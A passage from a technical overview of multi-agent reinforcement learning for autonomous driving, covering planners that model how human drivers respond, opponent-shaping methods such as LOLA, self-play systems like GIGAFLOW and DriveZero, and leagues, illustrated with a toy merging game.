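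The advantage disappeared when the opponent followed the learner. Such an opponent has no destination of its own to infer, because where it goes next depends on where the learner goes. A faces the same problem in the merging game when the other driver waits to see what A does before choosing.

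## Allowing for how other drivers react and learn

When car B's driver waits for car A to move first, A needs a response model to predict how B would respond to each of A's options. B's policy may also change over many encounters, partly because of how A has treated B. To predict these changes, A needs a model of how B learns.

### Planning against a response model

Suppose A can commit first in the merging game, by visibly speeding up or slowing down, and B then picks its best reply. If A goes, B yields and A gets 3. If A yields, B goes and A gets 1, so A should go. If A had instead assumed that B would go half the time whatever A did, A would have chosen to yield.

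The plan fails badly if B doesn't yield as expected. If B yields to a committed car with probability $r$, A's expected payoff is $13r - 10$ from going and 1 from yielding. A should therefore go only if $r$ is above 11/13, or about 85%.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner on this idea. It solves one optimisation inside another:

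$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x, u_R) \approx \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u_R$ the automated car's planned actions, $u_H$ the human driver's actions, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ their rewards. The human's reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance to lane boundaries and other cars. The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make recorded driving close to optimal. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the recordings came from a driving simulator and describes the result as a leader–follower game with the automated car as leader.

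A planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind, while the planner with the response model merges in front, predicting that the human will brake. When the researchers gave it other goals, it blocked two lanes so that the human would move to a third, and backed up slightly at a four-way stop so that the human would go first. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres as signals. After a user study in which people drove the other car, Sadigh and colleagues concluded that the planner could change people's driving as intended. Sadigh calls the resulting driving more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer".

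However, the modelled human has an unrealistic advantage because $u_H^*$ depends on the automated car's whole plan, while a real driver has seen only the beginning of it. The modelled human also never tries to influence the automated car in return.

Drivers differ, so the planner may also need to estimate the human's weights while driving. Sadigh and colleagues therefore reward the planner for reducing the entropy of the car's belief, a measure of its uncertainty. In the earlier braking example, seeing B brake raised the probability of a yielder from 0.5 to 0.8, which cut the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72. The reward can make a car inch forward at an intersection to find out whether the other driver will let it through. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that such probing significantly outperformed passive observation.

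### Several opponents and several lanes

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, extend this kind of planning to several opponents on multi-lane roads. Their response model is simple. When the planning car is beside an opponent's lane and slightly ahead, the opponent aims for the speed

$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{car}} + \theta\,\Delta v$$

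A cautious opponent ($\theta = -1$) slows below the planning car's speed and opens a gap, while an aggressive one ($\theta = +1$) closes the gap. Once the planning car moves into the lane, either type follows it at a normal distance.

The planner repeats four steps:

1. It updates the probability that each opponent is cautious, using Bayes' rule and the opponent's latest acceleration.
2. It builds a tree of possible futures by sampling the opponents' reactions.
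3. It chooses a lane and a position relative to each opponent (ahead, behind or on either side), together with the accelerations that give the lowest expected cost over the tree.
4. It carries out the first action and starts again.

The car probes other drivers even though its cost contains no separate reward for information. Later branches of the tree use the updated probabilities, so an action that reveals an opponent's type can lower the expected cost. In one ramp merge, the car accelerated at 0.8 seconds, the opponent gave way, and the car merged ahead at 5.2 seconds without braking. In a roundabout in CARLA, the car left at its exit if the other driver yielded and drove another lap if not.

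The main difficulty is computation. On a three-lane highway with 8 to 20 other vehicles, the planner considers up to five opponents at a time, and each planning problem has 819 integer variables. Zhu and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 1,000 solved problems to predict the discrete choices. Its predictions were confident enough to fix 76.3% of the choices in advance, and 99.95% of those matched the full solution. This made planning 2.5 times as fast on average, but planning still mostly took 0.3 to 0.65 seconds, and the car needs a new plan every 0.2 seconds.

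The tests are weak evidence about real traffic, because every simulated opponent follows the planner's own response model. Dai and colleagues at least tested their planner against IDM cars, which didn't follow its model of how drivers decide. The tree's 31 nodes also allow for only four futures, while five opponents of two types can be combined in 32 ways. And the opponents react only to the planning car, not to each other. *Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles via Estimated HMMs* (Heiker, Quan and Falcone, 2026) avoids this last simplification by modelling the decisions of a group of human drivers jointly, as one hidden state that changes over time.

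### How people respond

Human drivers can respond in the opposite way to what a simple model predicts. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) estimated how a human driver's acceleration depends on the position of an automated car. In one intersection scenario, drivers braked when they were close to a car that yielded but accelerated when they were close to one that didn't, because they expected that car to clear the intersection quickly. A planner that assumed assertive driving always makes people brake would have been wrong in this scenario.

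People may also miss a subtle signal. *In the driver's mind* (2024) had 30 people in a driving simulator decide whether to overtake while another vehicle approached. The researchers found no evidence that brief decelerations by the oncoming vehicle affected the decisions or how long they took. Thirty people may be too few to detect a small effect, but the result counts against planners that rely on slight changes of speed to signal to other drivers.

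### Learning with the other driver's learning in mind

A response model assumes that B's way of responding stays the same. Opponent shaping drops this assumption. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its policy parameters $\theta_1$ to increase its expected return $V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ against the other's present policy. A LOLA learner instead increases

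$$V^1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V^2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

$\Delta\theta_2$ is the other agent's next learning step, and $\eta$ is its size. Because $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the learner can influence what the other agent learns by changing its own policy.

In the merging game, each policy has a single parameter, the probability of yielding. Suppose both are 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.1. B's slope is $11 - 14y_A = 4$, so A expects B's yielding probability to rise by 0.4, to 0.9. If A yielded 45% of the time instead of 50%, B's would rise to 0.97. The slope for A's own yielding probability depends on how much of this A takes into account:

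| What A takes into account | Slope |
|---|---|
| B's present policy | +4 |
| B's next policy, as a fixed forecast | 4 − 5.6 = −1.6 |
| B's next policy and A's influence on it | 4 − 5.6 − 8.4 = −10 |

The −5.6 arises because going is more attractive against a car that yields 90% of the time. The −8.4 is the shaping term. By yielding less, A teaches B to yield more, which benefits A. As a result, the LOLA learner starts to yield less often, whereas an ordinary learner would yield more often.

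Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the approach in the second row to Zhang and Lesser, who proved that it converges in two-player, two-action games. The third row uses the full derivative, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) presents it. The original LOLA update leaves out the −5.6 and gives −4.4, which points in the same direction.

The change of direction also depends on how fast A thinks B learns. The full slope is $4 - 140\eta$, which is negative only if $\eta$ is above about 0.029. With the step of 0.02 used earlier for two ordinary learners, the slope would be +1.2, and A would still learn to yield more.

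### When both cars push

If only A uses LOLA and both cars have a step size of 0.1, A's yielding probability falls to zero after one update. B's probability rises to 0.9 and then to 1, after which A gets 3 at every meeting and B gets 1.

If both cars use LOLA, their probabilities of yielding fall to zero. Each car predicted that the other would yield 90% of the time, but they crash every time they meet and lose 10 each. More training doesn't help, because each car calculates that an ordinary learner in the other's position would switch to yielding at its next learning step, so each keeps going.

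*COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because LOLA agents assume they can shape a naive opponent without having to adapt to being shaped themselves. COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Another successor, Stable Opponent Shaping, interpolates between LOLA and the more stable forecast-only method, as *LOQA* (2024) explains.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma turns out differently

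LOLA is best known for producing cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. In a single round, defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so neither player can change the other's incentive.

This is possible because the game is repeated. Foerster and colleagues let the players remember the previous round, so a player could learn tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. With their discount factor of 0.96, a player facing tit-for-tat gets −25 in total by always cooperating and −48 by always defecting. A LOLA learner can learn to reciprocate because doing so teaches the other player to cooperate.

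Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, compared with 20.8% and −1.98 for pairs of ordinary learners. In a separate comparison, a LOLA learner paired with an ordinary one got −1.28, while the ordinary learner got −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners paired together, so the LOLA learner's shaping wasn't purely at the other's expense.

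In each game, LOLA favours behaviour that makes the other player's next learning step more useful to the learner. That behaviour is reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma with memory and pushing in the merging game without memory. Two drivers who met repeatedly and remembered their last meeting could take turns and average a payoff of 2 each, but they would have to recognise each other.

In its basic form, LOLA also needs the other agent's policy parameters and return, which a driver wouldn't have. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the parameters from the other agent's behaviour. In their game, two agents collect coloured coins, and an agent loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to the parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate them.

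Agents may be able to cooperate without explicitly shaping each other's learning. According to HyperAI, a website that summarises research, a 2026 method produced robust cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by training agents against varied partners. The agents learned to adapt to a partner during play, without calculating the partner's learning step.

### Tracking a partner that changes slowly

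A driver can track changes in another driver's policy without trying to cause them. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues distinguish single-episode modelling, in which an agent meets randomly chosen opponents, from cross-episode modelling, in which it keeps meeting the same opponents as they change. They class opponent shaping as cross-episode modelling, along with GSCU and LILI, two methods that represent a strategy as a learned code. GSCU uses past episodes to maintain a belief about the opponent's current code. LILI predicts the code for the next episode and keeps it fixed throughout.

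Suppose B's yielding rate over three batches of meetings is 90%, 85% and 80%. The average is 85%, which is above the threshold of 79%, so A would go if it relied on the average. If A extrapolates the trend instead, it expects 75% next, and at that rate going is worth −0.25 and yielding +0.25. The forecast is useful only if A can link all three batches to the same driver, or to a population that is changing in the same direction.

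### Active Markov Games

Gui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Agents*, bring changing strategies into the description of the game itself. In their Active Markov Game, the next state depends on everyone's current policies as well as on the present state and actions:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, \boldsymbol{\pi}_t)$$

Rewards also depend on the policies. This is an odd way to describe a single moment in traffic, because a braking car moves the same way whatever policy made it brake. It makes more sense over a longer period, because two drivers who both yield now may behave differently at the next junction, and their current policies contain information about this that their present actions don't.

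Gui and colleagues train by co-evolution, optimising the tested car's policy together with a diverse pool of opponent strategies so that each side adapts to the other. They want the car to handle many changing strategies, whereas LOLA is designed to steer one opponent's learning. In CARLA, at intersections without traffic lights and in rare scenarios, the car succeeded in 98% of tests and outperformed PPO, DDPG (a method for continuous actions) and independent PPO. *Beyond Rule-Based Agents* reports a 2% collision rate.

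The result supports training against varied opponents that adapt. The new kind of game may not have been necessary, since an engineer could train against the same pool in an ordinary Markov game. A collision rate of one in 50 tests would be far too high on real roads, although the tests deliberately included difficult situations.

### Should cars try to influence other drivers?

An automated car cannot avoid having some influence on other drivers, because they react to it whether or not it plans for this. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a planner may never merge into dense traffic if it ignores other drivers' willingness to yield.

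Other drivers may take advantage of an automated car that is always cautious. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites Millard-Ball's argument that if an automated car always yields, everyone else's best strategy is to take the gap. It also describes a field experiment in which Soni and colleagues found that people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated car. The researchers attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving.

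The strongest objection to influence is that it exploits cautious drivers. The planner of Zhu and colleagues merges ahead of an opponent it has identified as cautious and gives way to an aggressive one. In the merging game, the cautious driver would get 1 and the aggressive one 3. If people noticed this, they would have a reason to drive aggressively, or at least to look aggressive while the car was probing them. By rewarding aggression, the planner would then have helped to make its own estimates less reliable.

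An automated car can also use its influence on other drivers to help them. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) penalizes the car for inconveniencing the human driver. In simulated lane changes without this penalty, the car cut in with a small gap and forced the human to brake. As the weight on the penalty increased, the car left a larger gap, until the human could keep the same speed. If the human was approaching faster, the courteous car merged behind. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the automated car probes how fast the other driver wants to go and slows down to create a gap if that driver wants to go fast. This raised the other car's speed by 20.04%. A passive version never created the gap, because it wrongly inferred that the other driver was content with the automated car's speed.

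Such courtesy works within one encounter, but the case for shaping what people learn is much weaker because most encounters are between strangers. B learns from every car it meets. If A accounts for 1% of those meetings, A's effect on B's learning is a hundredth as large, and the shaping term in the merging game shrinks from −8.4 to −0.084. Most of the benefit of teaching B to yield would also go to other drivers.

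A single car has almost no reason to teach people to give way, but the operator of a large fleet could have one, because a person who meets two of its cars meets the same policy twice. If the fleet accounts for half of B's meetings, the shaping term is −4.2. Foerster and colleagues give fleets of autonomous cars as an example of learning in rounds, in which a company periodically retrains its policy on data from the road and releases the new version. If two operators both tried to teach people to give way, each assuming that the other's cars were ordinary learners, they would repeat the mistake of the two LOLA cars.

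## Training one shared policy against copies of itself

Two fleets can clash because their operators train them separately. Inside one simulator, engineers can avoid this by giving every road user the same policy, which then learns by driving among copies of itself. This is self-play with shared parameters, and it repeats five steps:

1. Every simulated road user runs the same network on its own observation and picks its own action.
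2. The simulator moves everyone and gives each road user a reward for its own driving.
3. All of this experience goes into one buffer.
4. Once the buffer is full, PPO updates the network and discards the data.
5. Every road user switches to the updated network.

*TerraTransfer* (2026) describes training one shared policy against copies of itself. This method collects training data efficiently, because a scene with 50 cars produces 50 cars' worth of experience. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that training a single policy saves computing time and memory. All the cars use the same network, but each receives its own reward, so each still tries to reach its own destination.

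Sharing a network doesn't make the traffic stationary, since every update changes all the other cars too. PPO still helps, as it does with separate learners, because it trains on recent data and changes the policy in small steps. The other cars are always as skilled as the learner, which provides what *TerraZero* (2026) calls an automatic curriculum.

The drawback is that all the cars change in the same direction at once. Suppose every car in the merging game yields 90% of the time. Going is then worth more than yielding, so one batch can cut the yielding rate to 72% with a clip of 0.2. Because both cars change, crashes rise from 1% of meetings to 7.8%. Going is now worth −0.64 and yielding 0.28, so the next batch pushes all the cars back toward yielding.

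Training with fixed partners would keep the environment stationary, but the policy would learn only about those partners. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some cars against replayed human drivers. These cars had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2 to 0.3% when driving among the replayed drivers, but 0.8 to 1.2% in self-play.

### Identical cars can get stuck

When two separate learners played the merging game, a small initial difference between them grew until one always went first. Two copies of one network have no such difference, so if they also receive identical observations, they must yield with the same probability. With the same step size of 0.02, their shared yield rate starts at 50%, rises to 58%, then 64%, and settles at 11/14, or 79%. This equilibrium was unstable for the separate learners, but sharing the network makes it stable. The cars crash in one meeting out of 22, and each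 gets an average payoff of 0.21.

The solution is to give the network an input that differs between the cars. If the input is "uphill" or "downhill", the network can learn a separate yielding rate for each position. The two rates then diverge, as they did for separate learners, and one position gets priority. A car that is uphill half the time averages 2 per meeting.

Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a shared network can reach optimal policies if each agent's observation includes a signal of which agent it is. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) reports that, without such a signal, forcing identical parameters can make the outcome exponentially worse as agents are added. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement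 Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, found that sharing among all agents helps in some environments and hurts in others, so they shared networks only within groups of agents with similar abilities and goals.

Perfect symmetry is rare in traffic because one car is nearly always closer or faster. But a lorry and a bicycle still need to drive differently, so a shared policy usually takes the vehicle's size and other properties as inputs.

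### Why guarantees from board games don't carry over

Self-play became famous through chess and Go, which are zero-sum games (one player's gain is the other's loss) with perfect information (nothing is hidden). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, explains that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in such games. In other games, it can cycle through strategies instead. This can happen even in rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, because the players choose at the same moment.

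Reaching an equilibrium is also more useful in a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, including one it did not face in training. If two laboratories find equilibria separately, each policy will still get at least this minimum when it plays the other.

The merging game has no such property, because cars that have learned opposite conventions can crash. Convergence in training therefore does not guarantee that a policy will work with cars it did not train with. Adding players weakens the theoretical guarantees further. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in six-player poker, an equilibrium strategy no longer limits how much the others can exploit a player.

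Driving has many players, hidden goals and a shared interest in avoiding crashes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* acknowledges that self-play has succeeded mostly in zero-sum games, and driving probably isn't one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether self-play works for driving.

### GIGAFLOW's training world

The largest such experiment used GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training system built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without any recordings of human drivers. The training covered about 9,500 years of experience in a trillion steps, 50 times as many steps as Cornelisse and colleagues used, and took under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million km, the run would cost under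 $8,000.

The simulated world is simple, with eight synthetic maps covering 136 km of road. The simulator stretches, skews and mirrors these maps into 128 variants. It runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with between one and 150 road users. They start at random positions and drive for up to six minutes towards random destinations, with up to three waypoints. Traffic jams, merges and blocked junctions arise without scripted scenarios because many cars are driving to their destinations at once.

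Each road user observes the position, heading, speed and size of up to 20 others within 200 metres, but not their goals or acceleration. The policy chooses among 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The policy network and a nearly identical critic network have about three million parameters each, so the widely quoted six million includes the critic, which the car doesn't need for driving.

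Skills developed slowly. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one, and every car ran the current policy. After 100 million training steps, the cars were still leaving their lanes and crashing. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars in the left lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, all the cars merged reliably. The policy needed the full trillion steps to learn to merge three streams of traffic without lights.

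Some details of the simulated world compensate for weaknesses in the training method. Discounting makes delayed rewards worth less, so a long red light would teach the policy to drive through. GIGAFLOW multiplies future rewards by 0.999 for every 0.3 seconds of delay, so waiting 10 seconds reduces the reward for reaching a goal by about 3%, and waiting a minute reduces it by 18%. If the penalty for crossing a red light were 10% of that reward, the policy would learn to stop for the short light and run the long one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. The policy still waits at longer ones in tests, which they attribute to its reactive design. It has no memory, so its decisions can't depend on how long it has waited.

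### Drivers with hidden priorities

If every car had the same reward, the policy would meet only one kind of driver at a time. GIGAFLOW avoids this with reward conditioning. At the start of each episode, every road user draws random weights for the parts of its reward, such as collisions, comfort and keeping to the lane. The weights $w_i$ are also an input to the policy:

$$r_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\, f_{i,k}, \qquad a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o_i, w_i)$$

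Here $f_{i,k}$ is part $k$ of driver $i$'s reward. One network therefore learns many driving styles, and engineers can select a style after training by setting the weights.

The reward for reaching a goal is 1, and the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is between 1 and 4, depending on the weight the driver gives to collisions. Drivers with a low weight take more risks. In the merging game, if a driver's crash penalty were 0 instead of 10, going would be the better choice as long as the other car went less than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 10, that threshold is 21%.

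No driver can see another driver's weights, so relying on others to cooperate is risky. Suppose everyone else in the merging game reliably gives way to car A. A could first check whether the other car is slowing, but the delay would reduce its reward by 0.2. A's reward is 2.8 if it checks and 3 if it goes at once, so training would remove the check. Now suppose one driver in ten never gives way. Checking then gives an average reward of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 = 2.6, while going at once gives only 1.7, so training favours the check. If A could read the other driver's weights, it could skip the check with careful drivers, but it would then depend on information that isn't available on real roads.

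GIGAFLOW also varies the vehicles' length, from 0.8 to 7 metres, and their response to the throttle and steering, by up to 25%. Each driver's network receives its own vehicle's properties, but other drivers can see only its size. In addition, up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The network controlling these drivers has no input that reveals the fault, so their behaviour gives no warning. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues exclude these drivers' experience from training, so the policy learns to deal with them without learning to drive like them.

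This variety trains the policy to be cautious more than to model other drivers. Without memory, the policy can't count how often another car has braked, as car A did in the earlier example. It can react to a car's current speed and position, but it can't use what happens during an encounter to estimate how its driver tends to behave.

The variety also has limits. Chang and colleagues note that all of GIGAFLOW's road users share one model of motion and one way of choosing goals, so a simulated pedestrian in effect behaves like a very small car. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drove nuPlan scenes with 200 random sets of weights, the preferred position in the lane produced the largest differences. The collision weight wasn't among the six that explained the most variation, but these scenes may have offered few chances to take risks. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* does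 confirm that reward conditioning worked for its own policies.

### Discarding uneventful driving

Most driving is uneventful. Once the policy can follow a straight road, the critic predicts the return there almost perfectly, so the advantage is close to zero and the network learns almost nothing from these samples, even though computing an update from them takes as long as from a near miss.

Advantage filtering discards samples with small advantages before the update. It keeps a moving average of the largest absolute advantage in each batch and drops every sample whose absolute advantage is below 1% of that average. If the average is 10, the threshold is 0.1, so the filter drops a moment on an empty road with an advantage of 0.02 but keeps a crash with an advantage of −8. PPO weights each sample by its advantage, so about 400 of these empty-road moments would count as much as the one crash.

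The filter removed about 80% of samples on average and over 90% early in training. This made training 2.3 times as fast, increasing its speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. The final policy also improved, which surprised Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. Without the filter, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one CARLA benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in self-play before time ran out.

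### Scores without training on the benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy zero-shot, without training it on the benchmarks. They reran the earlier system themselves to get its CARLA figures.

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official testing routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 with IDM cars | 93.8 | 92.2 |
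| Waymax with IDM cars | 99.16 | 94.3 |

One policy outperformed specialists on all the benchmarks, even though it had not been trained on any real map, but its leads are not directly comparable across benchmarks. On Val14, lane-following with collision checks already scores about 92, which left little room for improvement. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the Waymax score, which multiplies the share of scenes without a collision or road departure by a measure of distance driven. The recorded human drives score at most 99.07 on it. The collision rate is more informative, at 0.43% for GIGAFLOW and 4.59% for the best earlier system, a network that imitates human drivers.

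In both the nuPlan and Waymax tests, the surrounding cars start where real cars were, but IDM then controls them, so the paper's abstract is misleading when it describes the tests as driving "amidst human drivers". The policy also received lists of objects rather than camera images.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched every collision and classified its cause. In Waymax, they found 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. They attributed 104 to unavoidable actions by IDM cars, such as swerving into the tested car. Another 78 scenes began with the tested car already touching something, usually a pedestrian. They judged the remaining five avoidable and attributed them to the policy. In nuPlan, they attributed none of the 15 collisions to the policy. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles running red lights.

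The developers judged their own system, but they published videos of the failures so that others could check. Even the favourable count is less reassuring than it seems, because the Waymax scenes last only eight seconds each. They total 98 hours, so five collisions amount to one in about 20 hours of driving.

The policy is better at driving safely than at driving like a human. On WOSAC, which compares simulated road users with real ones, it scored 0.62 under the 2023 formula. The real recording scored 0.72, the best entrant scored 0.66, and a policy that keeps every car still scored 0.50.

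### What 17.5 years between incidents means

GIGAFLOW's best-known result is that a car drives for 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, between incidents, which include any collision or departure from the road. This figure is an average over ten-minute drives. It is equivalent to about one incident per 920,000 drives, at a mean speed of roughly 20 km/h.

The test used an easier version of the training world. Each world had 50 cars instead of up to 150, with no artificial noise in their movements. The cars started with some space between them, and the traffic lights followed CARLA's normal system. The policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three. Each car also treated itself as 10 cm larger on every side as a safety margin. Most importantly, every car ran the same policy, with the collision and road-departure weights at their maximum.

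The result does show that the policy rarely makes mistakes of its own. Fifty cars with no shared plan kept traffic moving through junctions and merges with almost no collisions. They could not have done this if the policy occasionally chose erratic actions. The result also makes GIGAFLOW useful as a traffic simulator.

It doesn't show how the policy would do among people. All 50 cars had learned the same conventions and were as careful as the settings allowed. Two copies that both follow "uphill goes first" never crash in the merging game, even if every driver in the outside world follows the opposite rule. Cross-play, which *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* uses, could reveal this dependence on shared conventions, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't report a cross-play test. Distelzweig and colleagues found that their self-play policy, trained on a simpler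 reward than GIGAFLOW's, scored highest when the surrounding cars also ran self-play policies.

The GIGAFLOW paper gives human rates of one police-reported crash in about 829,000 km across the United States, and as many as one in 24,800 km in San Francisco. These rates aren't fairly comparable with the simulator's, because the simulator counts every touch, including those that nobody would report to the police, but has no drunk drivers, ice or faulty sensors.

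### Why DriveZero found no gain

DriveZero, from the car maker Xiaomi, seems to contradict GIGAFLOW, because none of its four self-play versions clearly outperformed the version that trained a single car. Over six nuPlan evaluations, the single-car version averaged 93.01 and the best self-play version 93.11, a difference that means little between individual training runs. The other three self-play versions averaged between 92.24 and 92.40.

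The two self-play designs have less in common than the name suggests:

| | GIGAFLOW | DriveZero's self-play versions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scenes | Random, on synthetic maps | 909,645 recorded scenes |
| Cars that run the policy | All, up to 150 | The tested car and up to 10 others |
| Remaining traffic | None | IDM cars and recordings |
| Length of a drive | Up to 6 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Reward weights | Random and hidden | Fixed |
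| Memory | None | The last 0.8 seconds |

*DriveZero* attributes self-play's lack of gain over single-car training to the nuPlan benchmark. The other vehicles in nuPlan are recordings or IDM cars, so handling drivers who react naturally does little to raise a score. This explanation is plausible, especially as the single-car version trained in these same two kinds of traffic and the best self-play version matched it despite that advantage.

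The lack of variety among DriveZero's copies may also matter. They all have the same reward, so they don't include the reckless and timid drivers that GIGAFLOW's random reward weights produce. However, more variety doesn't seem to help on this benchmark, since the three self-play versions that added disturbances or data augmentation all scored lower than the plain one.

The amount of training also differed, but this probably doesn't explain the result. The self-play versions trained in a quarter as many worlds for twice as many updates, or about 26 billion simulated moments instead of 52 billion. But up to 11 cars learned from each moment, so the self-play versions may have collected over five times as much driving experience.

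The experiments compared different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. DriveZero's developers tried to isolate the effect of self-play by keeping the simulator and learning method the same. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared their complete system, GIGAFLOW, with other people's systems. They trained a minimal single-car version for troubleshooting but don't report how it compared with the full system. GIGAFLOW's success could therefore come from the scale, the random worlds or the hidden weights as much as from self-play. A high nuPlan score evidently doesn't require self-play. On nuPlan's Val14 test, CaRL, which trains one car at a time without human data, scores 93.12 and DriveZero's single-car version scores 94.25, compared with 93.8 for GIGAFLOW.

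Xiaomi nonetheless uses the self-play version on its small fleet of test vehicles, because the developers expect that training with more natural interactions will help in real traffic. They have published a video of it driving on a crowded city road, but no comparison with the single-car version there. Finding out whether self-play helps would require training both versions with the same amount of computing and testing them among several kinds of driver.

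### Past versions and leagues

A policy trained only against its current self can forget how to deal with behaviour that it no longer meets. One remedy is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the network from earlier in training, and use some of them as partners. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of StarCraft II, describes this as an approximation of fictitious self-play, in which a player learns the best reply to the average of all past opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who faces an even mixture of past moves gains nothing by favouring any one move, so it stops cycling between them.

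Training against old versions of the policy can make a car too cautious around current ones. If half of its partners in the merging game are old versions that yield 50% of the time, the car learns to yield even though the current policy yields 90% of the time. A stale replay buffer had the same effect, but here the engineers choose the mixture deliberately, because a car that goes would average −3.5 against the old versions.

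A league also includes policies from other training runs or with other objectives. AlphaStar, the best-known example, learned StarCraft II in a growing league of varied players. Neither method comes with a general guarantee. According to *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), common rules for choosing opponents, such as using the latest version, the best past version or a random member of a population, may fail to converge even in simple two-player zero-sum games.

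Geles and colleagues compared these options in races of up to four drones, which fly through gates at over 20 metres per second. When four separate networks trained together with independent PPO, they almost never collided, because each had settled on its own line through the course. But when copies of any one of them raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the race on average. Policies trained against their own past checkpoints and policies trained in a league both completed about 90% in the same test.

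In 64,000 simulated races between policies from all the training methods, the league's policies had the highest completion rate, while policies trained only against past checkpoints reached about 80%. The league's policies were also slightly faster, at 4.96 seconds a lap against 5.06. Part of this lead may come from familiarity, because two of the methods that supplied the test opponents also supplied the league's fixed training opponents. Racing is also more competitive than ordinary traffic.

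GIGAFLOW doesn't use checkpoints or a league. One network controls every car, so a single batched calculation can choose all their actions, which is a large part of why it is so fast. A league would need a separate calculation for every member. Random reward weights provide some of the variety that a league would, with almost no extra computation.

A reckless driver and a careful one from the same training run may still follow the same conventions, because they learned from the same traffic. Both may expect the uphill car to go first, for example. Past checkpoints have the same problem once the run has settled on a rule. A league with members from separate runs could include some drivers that expect the uphill car to go first and others that expect the downhill car to, so its policies would have to infer which rule the other driver is following.

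## How drivers settle who goes first without messages

A driver who doesn't know which rule the other driver follows can still watch how the other car moves. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) calls it implicit communication when one road user reads another's motion as a signal. This needs no radio link, but *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such signals are often ambiguous, because the same action both performs the task and sends the message. A driver who slows before a narrow stretch may be giving way or looking for a house number.

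People depend on motion far more than on deliberate signals. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan et al., 2020) covers 701 observed encounters between vehicles and pedestrians in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles sounded a horn or flashed their lights, and only about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture. All the sites had speed limits of about 50 km/h, and gestures may be more common on slower streets.

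### Two copies with nothing to tell them apart

Two copies of one network that receive identical observations in the merging game settle on yielding with probability 11/14. They crash in 4.6% of meetings and both wait in 62%, so one goes while the other yields in only 34%. Trying again after a standoff doesn't solve the problem, because if the cars repeat the game with the same probabilities until at least one goes, 12% of meetings end in a crash.

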